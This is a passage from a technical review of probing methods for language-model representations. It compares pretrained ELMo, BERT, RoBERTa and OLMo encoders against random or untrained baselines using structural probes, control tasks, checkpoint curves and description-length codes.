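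Hewitt and Manning's inspection of the trees fits this explanation. They report that Proj0's trees improve on the chain "with mostly simple deviations from linearity". They conclude that the probe can't simply learn to parse from any informative vectors, and that ELMo and BERT encode whole trees. The scores support them up to a point. Proj0 beats the chain by 10.9 points, so the probe does learn some syntax from its training data, but Proj0 still scores 17.2 points below ELMo's first LSTM layer.

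They also trained a probe to predict each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector after multiplication by *B*. They took the word with the smallest predicted depth as the root, which is usually the main verb. This was correct in 54.3% of sentences with the word layer alone, 64.4% with Proj0 and 86.5% with ELMo's first LSTM layer.

### Distance and familiar words

Later work on structural probes helps explain why a random layer can score so well. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on BERT-large and two language models with 7 billion parameters. The probes were more likely to link two words the closer they were in the sentence. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points.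 In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link *are* to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. They still far outperformed a baseline based on word distance alone.

An overall UUAS doesn't show such differences between links. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each grammatical relation separately in five models. In all five, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Probes did best on relations with a small, fixed vocabulary, such as the auxiliary in a passive verb, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Together with Tenney and colleagues' results on distant words, this suggests that ELMo's lead over Proj0 comes disproportionately from longer links, but Hewitt and Manning didn't break down their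 scores by link length.

Some of the lead may also come from information about which words tend to occur together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences with invented words in place of many real ones but the grammar intact. BERT's lead in distance correlation over a baseline that uses only sentence length fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the linear chain's 0.584. With a probe trained to recover links rather than distances, BERT still led static word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drops may reflect weaknesses in the probes rather than the models. They did not test an untrained LSTM or Transformer, so it is unclear how much of the gain over Proj0 would remain under the same test.

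An untrained encoder's score on one corpus doesn't carry over to another. Probes on 13 language models in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) peaked at between 56% and 67% UUAS on web text, while Proj0, which uses a random LSTM, reached 59.8% on newspaper text with a different annotation scheme. These numbers don't establish that some of the models are no better than a random LSTM, because they don't show what Proj0 would score on the web text.

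### Selectivity of ELMo and Proj0

In the third study, Hewitt and Liang compare Proj0 with both of ELMo's LSTM layers and show why equal accuracy can be misleading. They test probes on part-of-speech tagging and on their control task, which gives each word type a random tag that a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

The second real task was to identify each word's head, the word above it in the parse tree. In the control for this task, each word type was randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The table gives the results for a linear probe on tags and a bilinear probe on heads. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a learned matrix and then by the other word's vector.

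| Encoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer beats Proj0 by only 0.3 points on real tags. With a one-hidden-layer probe, it scores 97.0% to Proj0's 97.1%. Accuracy alone therefore gives little sign that the second layer has learned anything about part of speech. On random tags, however, the linear probe scores 10.5 points lower on the second layer than on Proj0. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on Proj0 rely on word identity, and that probes on the second layer, where word identity is harder to read, must use properties that emerged in training. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding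 that training makes neighbouring words harder to identify.

The inference is reasonable, but selectivity doesn't prove it. The control measures how well a probe can memorise words when it has no alternative, which doesn't show what the tagging probe used. The second layer also retains much of the information about word identity, since the linear probe still gets 65.2% of the random tags right there and the probe with a hidden layer gets 88.2%. Proj0 also provides more than word identity, because its word layer is pretrained and may already place nouns near other nouns. A high score on Proj0 can therefore also reflect categories learned by the word layer rather than by ELMo's LSTM layers.

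No comparable check exists for the structural probe. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that selectivity doesn't apply to reconstructing a tree, because the control tasks assign answers to word types and a tree belongs to a whole sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control task for heads avoids this problem by scoring each word's head separately, without requiring the answers to form a tree.

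### The share owed to training

One way to compare the studies is to calculate how much of the improvement from ELMo's word layer to its trained LSTM layers disappears when the LSTM weights are random.

| Measure | Word layer | Random LSTM layers | Trained LSTM layers | Share that needs training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge probing, average F1 | 75.4 | below 78.2 | 84.4 | over 70% |
| Tree links (UUAS) | 26.8 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 34% |
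| Distance correlation | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 26% |
| Root of the tree | 54.3 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 69% |

The share of ELMo's gain that needs training ranges from 26% to 69% within Hewitt and Manning's results, so it can't be a fixed property of ELMo. It depends heavily on how much word order alone helps with the task. When a probe has to find the links in a tree, knowing which words are adjacent solves almost half the problem, and any LSTM provides that information. Edge probing gives the probe the right pair of words, so adjacency helps less and learned features account for more of the gain. If the starting point for UUAS is the linear chain instead of the word layer, the share that needs training rises from 34% to 61%.

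The random encoders also differ. Tenney and colleagues used both of ELMo's layers with orthonormal weights and let the probe mix in the word layer, while Proj0 is a single layer with an ordinary random initialisation. Hewitt and Liang did not report scores for the word layer alone, so their results show the gain over the untrained encoder but not its share of the total gain over the word layer. For the first LSTM layer, the gain over the untrained encoder is 0.9 points on tags and 9.8 on heads, so training again helps more on the task that involves relations between words.

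The gain from training also depends on the probe. When White and colleagues replaced the structural probe's linear distance with a nonlinear one with the same number of parameters, multilingual BERT's UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. They take this as evidence that BERT encodes some of its syntax nonlinearly. But a stronger probe can help an untrained encoder more than a trained one. When Hewitt and Liang switched from the bilinear probe to one with a hidden layer, accuracy on heads rose by 2.8 points for ELMo's first LSTM layer and by 6.6 for the untrained Proj0, so the gain from training shrank from 9.8 points to 6.0.

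## What can a probe read from an untrained BERT?

The random versions of ELMo kept its pretrained word layer, but most studies of BERT randomise the embeddings too. Random attention also supplies less context than a random LSTM. A probe can therefore read less from an untrained BERT, so the pretrained model's gain over it is usually larger. That gain is also harder to interpret, because simple features such as the distance between two words often predict the labels better than a random BERT does.

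### Ten sentence tasks, layer by layer

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran Conneau and colleagues' ten sentence-level tasks on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base and of a copy with all weights random. Their probe received only the vector at the special token that opens every BERT input. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer, with the layer in brackets, and at layer 12. Each untrained score is the pretrained score minus the lead over the untrained model that Jawahar and colleagues report.

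| Task | Untrained, best layer | Pretrained, best layer | Untrained, layer 12 | Pretrained, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 92.5 (2) | 96.2 (3) | 90.9 | 69.5 |
| Word content | 0.5 (3) | 69.8 (4) | 0.1 | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | 29.8 (1) | 41.3 (6) | 27.8 | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | 55.2 (2) | 84.1 (7) | 39.3 | 76.5 |
| Bigram shift | 50.1 (7) | 87.0 (9) | 50.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | 63.8 (1) | 90.0 (9) | 61.8 | 89.5 |
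| Subject number | 67.4 (1) | 88.1 (6) | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Object number | 63.7 (3) | 82.2 (7) | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Odd man out | 50.6 (10) | 65.2 (12) | 49.9 | 65.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.3 (10) | 78.7 (9) | 49.5 | 74.9 |

The untrained model does clearly better than the pretrained one on only one task, sentence length, where it is ahead from layer 6 upwards. It scores between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer, while the pretrained model falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12. On all other tasks, the untrained model is behind at every layer, except on odd man out at layer 1, where both models are at chance.

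Uniform attention probably explains why probes of an untrained BERT predict sentence length so well and word content so poorly. The opening token receives an average of all the word vectors and position vectors in the sentence. The position part of this average is identical in any two sentences with the same number of tokens, so a probe can learn to predict length from it. The word part differs from sentence to sentence, and each word contributes only a small share of it. On word content, the untrained BERT never does better than guessing, whereas Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM scored 88.8%.

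That LSTM had pretrained embeddings and took the maximum over all positions, so the two results differ in more than architecture. Results also depend heavily on which vectors the probe receives. Acs and colleagues' probes could read grammatical features from a fully random multilingual BERT because they received the vector of the word being tested. If Jawahar and colleagues had pooled over all the tokens, their untrained scores would probably have been higher and the gains smaller.

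They suggest that pretraining makes BERT store more complex information in place of surface features such as length. That may be right, but the upper layers could instead hold length in a form that is hard to decode, as Conneau and colleagues suggested for words in their autoencoder.

The untrained scores are more useful for interpreting the differences between layers. Most scores in the untrained BERT hardly change with depth, unlike those in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. Tense, for example, stays between 61.8% and 63.8%. The rises and falls across the pretrained model's layers must therefore come mostly from training. Top constituents is an exception, because its untrained score drops by 16 points between layers 2 and 12. The pretrained model scores highest on this task at layer 7, but because of that drop, its lead over the untrained model is largest at layers 9 and 10.

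Jawahar and colleagues summarise pretrained BERT as encoding surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, but their results do not fit this order neatly. Subject number, which they class as semantic, peaks at layer 6, and bigram shift, which they class as syntactic, peaks at layer 9.

### Parsing from attention weights

A probe can also use the attention weights instead of the vectors. Each BERT layer computes attention several times in parallel, with separate weights, and each of these computations is called an attention head. BERT-base has 144 of them. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, trained a probe to find every word's parent in the parse tree from these weights. If α*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ is the attention that head *k* pays from word *i* to word *j*, the probability that *i* is the parent of *j* is

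p(*i* | *j*) ∝ exp( Σₖ *w*ₖ α*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ + *u*ₖ α*ᵏ*ⱼᵢ ).

The probe learns only *w*ₖ and *u*ₖ, which determine how much each head counts in each direction. A second version computes these weights from the two words' pretrained GloVe embeddings, so it can learn, for instance, to rely on a particular head when the words are *the* and *cat*.

For the control, Clark and colleagues kept BERT's pretrained word and position embeddings and randomised all its other weights. They also trained a small network on the two words' GloVe embeddings and the distance between the words, without giving it any attention weights.

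| Information used | Correct parents (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the next word | 26 |
| Random attention and GloVe | 30 |
| Distance and GloVe | 58 |
| Pretrained attention | 61 |
| Pretrained attention and GloVe | 77 |

The gain over random attention is 47 points, but much of it follows from the formula. If attention were uniform, every α would equal 1/*n* in a sentence of *n* words, and the exponent would reduce to one term that depends on the candidate parent and one that depends on the word *j*. The second term is the same for all candidates, so it cancels out. The probe would then have to rank the candidates in the same order for every word, so it could learn that verbs tend to be parents but not that *the* belongs with *cat*. Real random attention is slightly uneven, which helps the probe only a little.

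A probe that uses only distance and word embeddings gets 58% right without BERT, and pretrained attention weights add 19 points to that. This 19-point gain is a better measure of Clark and colleagues' result than the 47-point gain over untrained BERT. Hewitt and Manning's random LSTM was a much harder baseline to beat because its vectors contained information about nearby words.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) used no trained probe in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* For each of BERT-large's 384 attention heads, they linked each word to the word it attended to most. They ignored the direction of the link and reported the best head for each grammatical relation. One baseline was a BERT-large with all its weights random. Another always chose the most common offset for the relation, such as the next word for an adjective.

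| Relation | Random BERT | Most common offset | Pretrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 16.8 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| Object | 12.9 | 40.5 | 86.4 |
| Determiner | 12.6 | 56.7 | 96.3 |
| Adjective | 11.1 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Adverb | 11.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| Clause as subject | 22.2 | 25.9 | 48.1 |

The random scores are close to what guessing would produce. In a 20-word sentence, two words that each point at random have about a 10% chance of being linked in at least one direction. Picking the best of 384 heads raises this a little, and more so for rare relations such as clausal subjects, where a few chance matches change the score.

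Pretrained BERT beats random BERT by 73 points on both objects and adjectives. It beats the offset rule by 46 points on objects but by only 5 on adjectives, because an adjective usually stands right before its noun and the offset rule finds 78.7% of those links. The offset rule beats random BERT on 14 of the 15 relations that Htut and colleagues list.

They also built a complete tree from each head's attention weights. The pretrained models' trees were clearly better than random BERT's, but not much better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the method was given the correct root and the chain was not. If random BERT had been the only baseline, the trees would have looked like strong evidence of parsing. Htut and colleagues conclude that some heads specialise in particular relations but none parses whole sentences.

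### Memorisable items in edge-probing tests

Earlier studies had found that random and pretrained encoders scored almost the same on some edge-probing tasks. The usual explanation was that the probe learns the task by itself. Ray Choudhury and Kalra asked whether the test sets explained the similar scores instead. They collected 17 datasets covering ten tasks and probed BERT, RoBERTa and fully random copies of both, using either a linear probe or one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The probes received the top layer's vectors, averaged over the span or the pair of spans.

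A test item counts as memorisable if it also occurs in the training data with a single label. By this exact-match rule, the memorisable share ranges from 98.1% for part of speech in the OntoNotes corpus to 3.4% for relations such as cause and effect. A second rule covers items with several labels in the training data, for which a probe could exploit how often each label occurs. A third rule picks among the labels at random and serves as a baseline.

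Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the test items that each rule could solve and tested the same probes on the rest, leaving the training data unchanged. The table covers BERT with the hidden-layer probe on eight of the datasets. Its scores for the full test sets are calculated from the filtered scores and percentage drops that they report.

| Task | Memorisable items (%) | Random, full test | Pretrained, full test | Gap, full test | Gap, filtered test |
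|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 79.9 | 97.3 | 17.4 | 55.0 |
| Short phrases (CoNLL) | 89.9 | 74.2 | 94.7 | 20.5 | 34.7 |
| Names (CoNLL) | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.9 | 11.9 | 29.3 |
| Names (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 59.7 | 89.3 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Dependency links (Penn) | 68.0 | 82.2 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Dependency labels (Penn) | 62.2 | 65.2 | 93.1 | 28.0 | 42.7 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 59.8 | 84.6 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
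| Relations (SemEval) | 3.4 | 26.1 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

Filtering widens the gap most where a word or phrase usually has one label, as with parts of speech and names. It makes no real difference for relations, where there is little to remove, or for dependency links. The frequency rule matters less than exact matches. On part of speech in the Penn Treebank, removing the items the rule solves lowers the random BERT's score by 6%, while removing exact matches lowers it by 41%.

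Coreference needed an extra correction. In 78% of the test pairs, the two phrases do not refer to the same thing, and filtering even raised the linear probe's scores. After Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers and removed the memorisable pairs, the probe with a hidden layer scored 85.9% on pretrained BERT and 73.1% on the randomly initialised copy.

These results support the claim that the random encoders' scores depend heavily on memorisation. They do less to explain why random and pretrained encoders score alike, because in this study their scores were mostly not close. Full-test scores can be recovered for 16 of the datasets, and on 13 of those the gap is at least 10 points before any filtering. The near-ties that prompted the study came from a comparison with ELMo that kept its pretrained word layer under random LSTMs. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the embeddings too,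 so they did not test the kind of encoder that had produced the near-ties.

The closest scores in their data have another cause, the limits of the linear probe. On the filtered dependency links, this probe scores 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with its random copy, and it scores slightly higher with the random RoBERTa than with the pretrained one. Its input is the average of two word vectors, so it scores each word separately and adds the scores. It can't represent whether the two words fit together, whichever encoder supplies the vectors. When the probe has a hidden layer, it scores above 80% with both BERTs.

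Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that probes based on description length may be unnecessary. They did not run any, so they have no measured gap for such probes. Their argument rests on a formula for the number of bits needed to encode a dataset *D* with a class of models:

*L*(*D*) = −log P(*D* | θ̂) + *K*, with *K* ≈ (*p*/2) log *n*.

The first term measures how badly the best-fitting model θ̂ predicts the labels. The second is a complexity penalty, which for large datasets depends only on the model's number of parameters *p* and the number of examples *n*. Both numbers are the same for a pretrained and a random encoder, so *K* cancels when the two are compared. They infer that description length has no inherent advantage over an ordinary probe when data is plentiful.

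The cancellation is correct, but the first term still depends on the vectors. It also measures the probabilities the probe assigns, which can differ between two encoders with the same accuracy. The approximation for *K* is also doubtful for some of their own probes. One with 1,024 hidden units on 768-dimensional vectors has close to 800,000 weights, while the smaller of their two proto-role datasets has 4,925 training examples. They limit the claim to large datasets and say they don't mean it as a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

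### Probe scores over the course of pretraining

Researchers can probe a model's checkpoints instead of comparing the finished model with a random one. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining. The checkpoint from step 0 is a fully random encoder with the same weights the pretrained model started from.

Liu and colleagues retrained RoBERTa for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones during the first 12,800. Their curves start from the initialised model. Their baselines include random guessing, fixed random word vectors and a linear probe on GloVe embeddings. Only one of their five groups of tests trains a probe, which is linear and labels words or pairs of words. The others compare the probabilities the model assigns to different sentences or missing words.

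RoBERTa's scores rose fastest on the probe tasks, coming within 3% of their maximum after about 20% of the training steps. It took 36% of the steps to learn to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, and more than half to learn most tests of facts and common sense. RoBERTa never learned many of the reasoning tasks. On one of them, judging whether something is always, sometimes or never true, it did best before any training.

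Liu and colleagues describe the 20% figure as the point by which 97% of the improvement had occurred, but they define the measure as 97% of the maximum score. The two measures differ when the untrained model already scores well. If a probe's score rises from 80% to 95%, 97% of the maximum is 92.2%, which is reached after only 81% of the improvement. A linguistic probe that starts high therefore seems to improve faster than a factual test that starts near zero, although the difference here is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

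The choice of probe matters even more. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer scored far higher than linear ones on the randomly initialised RoBERTa, and on some tasks nearly reached the highest score overall. The researchers used linear probes because those with a hidden layer would have shown almost no learning. The curves therefore measure how easily a linear classifier can extract a property, and they depend on the choice of probe from the first checkpoint on.

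*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the exercise on a current model, OLMo-2 1B. It trained linear probes at 37 checkpoints from the model's first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. In the simplest task, the probe separates sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". In a harder moral task, the sentences differ in milder words whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence, for example when someone gives a last loaf of bread to a *hungry* or a *wealthy* stranger. The table compares the probes with a classifier that uses only which words each sentence contains.

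| Task | Word-list classifier (%) | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe at step 36,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86 | 1,000 | 96.0 |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 80 | 2,000 | 97.6 |
| Moral meaning in context | 63 | 5,000 | 76.9 |
| Grammatical or not | 59 | 6,000 | 77.4 |

On morally loaded words, the untrained model scores 58.6% and the model at step 4,000 scores 94.2%. The word list solves 86% of the task, so most of that rise only brings the model up to the list's level. The four tasks also emerge in exactly the order of their word-list scores, so Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat the order as evidence that the model learns simple moral concepts before complex ones.

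A transfer test gives better evidence. It trains the probe on three types of moral sentence and tests it on a fourth that shares almost none of the decisive words. The untrained model scores 55%, about chance for this test, and the word-list classifier scores 60%. During pretraining, the model reaches about 82% by step 9,000 and stays there, a score that neither random weights nor familiar words can explain.

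Probes may be able to read grammatical endings from the start of training. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probes for inflection were already accurate at the earliest checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B and improved only slightly afterwards. Selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints, so the model did change in a way that accuracy barely showed. Probes for a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*, tended to become less accurate during training.

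A probe may be able to read word endings from a model that can't use them. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, measured the probability that Pythia models assign to correct and incorrect forms, such as *books* and *book* after "I love". The probability of the correct forms stayed flat at first, began to climb by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, the correct form was at least 30 times as probable as the incorrect one.

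Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used one task to compare what a probe can read from a model with what the model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to the model's internal states throughout one of them. A linear probe had to identify that sentence from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the model had to name it. Guessing at random would be right 11.1% of the time.

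| Training | Probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Finished base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

The untrained score shows that random attention carries a trace of the disturbance to later tokens. A separate experiment used three random networks, no question in the prompt, and a vector twice as large relative to the model's own vectors. In that experiment, a probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe could read the trace almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

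## Does description length separate pretrained from random encoders?

The gap between pretrained and untrained encoders depends on the probe's size and the number of labels, as Zhang and Bowman found for tagging. Researchers who wanted a clear gap had to limit one or the other by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead include the effort of learning the task in the score. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

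### The cost of a label

Suppose Alice has the vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from a frozen encoder and the label of each one, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The simplest method, the uniform code, uses only the number of possible labels, *K*. It takes log₂ *K* bits per label, or *n* log₂ *K* bits in total.

If the two share a probe that predicts the labels, Alice can give likely labels short codewords. There is a limit to this, because Bob must be able to tell where each codeword ends. That is possible only if the codeword lengths ℓ satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, so a shorter codeword for one label forces a longer one on another. The best use of this budget gives a label with probability *p* a length of −log₂ *p* bits. A label that the probe thought 99% likely then costs 0.014 bits, and one that it thought 1% likely costs 6.6. Probabilities multiply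 over the dataset, so the lengths add up:

*L*ₚ = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

This is the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimise in training. Training a probe therefore already shortens the code for its training labels.

### The cost of the probe

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, and sending it directly would take far more bits than sending the tags without it. In one of Voita and Titov's tagging experiments, the probe has about 2 million weights. At 16 bits each, these would take 33 million bits, while the uniform code can send all 950,000 tags in about 5 million.

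The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ. Alice then replaces the exact weights with a distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose value matters and wide for the rest. The codelength is

*L*ᵛᵃʳ = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [ Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ].

The second term is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels when Alice draws the weights from β. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the net number of bits needed to send the weights. Sending a particular draw takes −log₂ α(θ) bits, apart from a constant for precision. But Bob can later work out the random choices that produced the draw, so Alice can use those choices to carry other data. This recovers −log₂ β(θ) bits, and the expected difference is the KL term.

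For example, a single weight with a standard normal prior takes no bits to encode if β equals the prior, and about 6 bits if β is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training adjusts β to minimise the whole sum. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours zero weights, so training also removes units that take more bits to encode than they save.

The online code sends no weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*_S = *n*. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They train again on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and continue to the end:

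*L*ᵒⁿˡⁱⁿᵉ = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their vectors), summed over *i* from 1 to *S* − 1.

Here θᵢ are the weights learned from the first *t*ᵢ labels. Voita and Titov's first block ends at 0.1% of the data, and each later block ends at about twice the previous endpoint.

### An invented example

This example uses 1,000 tokens with four possible tags, split into blocks that end at tokens 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The table gives the code length of each block in bits for two invented encoders, calculated as the number of tokens in the block times the average loss per token.

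| Tokens to send | Labels the probe has learned from | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 1.5 = 150 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 1.0 = 200 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 | 600 × 0.4 = 240 |
| Total | | 430 | 790 |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits. Encoder B needs almost twice as many bits as A, yet the final probes could be equally accurate. A probe loses 0.2 bits per token if it always gives the right tag a probability of 87%, and 0.4 bits if it always gives it 76%. Both probes would then rank the right tag first for every token and score 100%. Also, 240 of B's 360 extra bits come from tokens 101 to 400, which the probes encoded after training on at most 200 labels. The final probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well the probes did at that stage.

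The sum is the area under a stepwise learning curve of loss against the number of training labels. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the first block is the whole training set and the second is all the held-out data. The only part of the sum that then depends on learning is the ordinary held-out cross-entropy. Smaller blocks add information about how fast the probe learns.

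### ELMo with trained and random layers

Voita and Titov applied both codes to seven edge-probing tasks, using ELMo and a copy with random orthonormal weights in its LSTM layers, as in Tenney and colleagues' study. They probed each layer separately. The table compares the word layer with the random and trained versions of the first LSTM layer. It gives online codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, word layer | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, word layer | Code, random | Code, trained |
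|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

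The trained layer has a shorter code than the random layer on every task. Part of speech looks like the best case for the method, since the two layers differ by 2.1 points in accuracy but the random layer's code is 53% longer. On coreference, the random layer's code is longer than the word layer's, although the random layer is slightly more accurate.

Much of the contrast with accuracy comes from the scale used, though. An accuracy of 95.7% instead of 97.8% means 4.3 errors per hundred words instead of 2.2, nearly twice as many. The next table divides the random layer's result by the trained layer's for errors and for both codes.

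| Task | Errors | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Constituents | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Dependencies | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Entities | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Semantic roles | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.34 |
| Coreference | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Relations | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

By this measure, constituents and relations are the only tasks on which the online code separates the two encoders clearly better than error rates do. The variational code separates them less well than error rates do on all seven tasks. For ELMo's second layer, the variational code on coreference is even shorter with the random encoder (54,300 bits) than with the trained one (56,800 bits), although accuracy is still higher with the trained one.

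Voita and Titov also conclude that the random encoder gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. They measure this by compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. For part of speech under the online code, compression is 24.5 for the word layer, 38.5 for the random layer and 58.8 for the trained layer, so the random layer's improvement over the word layer is 41% of the trained layer's. Measured in bits, however, it is 62%, because the random layer saves 168,000 bits and the trained layer saves 270,000. Under the variational code, the conclusion fails for part of speech and dependencies even when measured by compression, because the random layer is closer to the trained layer than to the word layer.

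They report that the two codes agree, which is true of most rankings but not of the relative sizes of the savings. On constituents, the random layer saves 12% as many bits as the trained layer under the online code and 53% as many under the variational code. On semantic roles, it saves 9% and 57% as many. The variational probe's training may explain part of this difference. On constituents, the variational probe is more accurate than the standard probe on the random layer (81.4% vs. 77.6%) but slightly less accurate on the trained layer. Penalizing weights that take many bits to encode seems to help most where the vectors contain a lot of irrelevant variation.

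Both codes give upper bounds on the true minimum, so the shorter of the two is the better estimate. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that variational codes are often loose and online codes much tighter. For random ELMo, however, the variational code is shorter on all seven tasks. Taking the shorter code for each encoder reduces the ratio on constituents from 1.90 to 1.54 and on semantic roles from 1.72 to 1.44. Part of the online code's large gap therefore arises because it compresses the random encoder's labels poorly.

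The variational code also shows how large a probe each encoder needs, and the sizes differ little between trained and random encoders. For part of speech, training the probe cut its two hidden layers to 42 and 172 units on the trained encoder and to 50 and 228 on the random one. For dependencies, the sizes were 38 and 85 on the trained encoder and 40 and 98 on the random one. Probe size differs far more between real and random labels. In a separate experiment on ELMo's first layer, a probe for real part-of-speech tags kept 55 and 35 units, while one for Hewitt and Liang's random tags kept 272 and 260.

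Codelength is nearly the same for both layers of random ELMo but usually differs between the trained layers. Voita and Titov infer that vectors change from layer to layer only because of a training objective. However, the two layers of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM differed on tagging. Random ELMo's layers may instead be similar because its weights are orthonormal, which preserves lengths and angles.

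### Dependence on the size of the dataset

A codelength depends on the size of the dataset, and the ranking of two encoders can change as the dataset grows. William Whitney and colleagues make this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Their example uses strings of *d* random bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the label as a single bit, sometimes flipped at random.

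Suppose that *d* is 100 and that the single bit is wrong in 10% of examples. Guessing the label from the single bit is right 90% of the time, however many examples there are, so each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode. With the raw string, each label takes a full bit for about the first 100 examples. Solving a set of linear equations then reveals the secret positions, and later labels need no further bits. The single bit therefore gives the shorter code for up to about 213 examples, and the raw string does after that.

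Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal with ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 labelled examples, the word layer had the shortest code, 12% shorter than the first LSTM layer's. With 474,838 examples, the word layer's code was 76% longer than the first LSTM layer's. A researcher with only the small dataset would have concluded that ELMo's LSTM layers add nothing useful for tagging.

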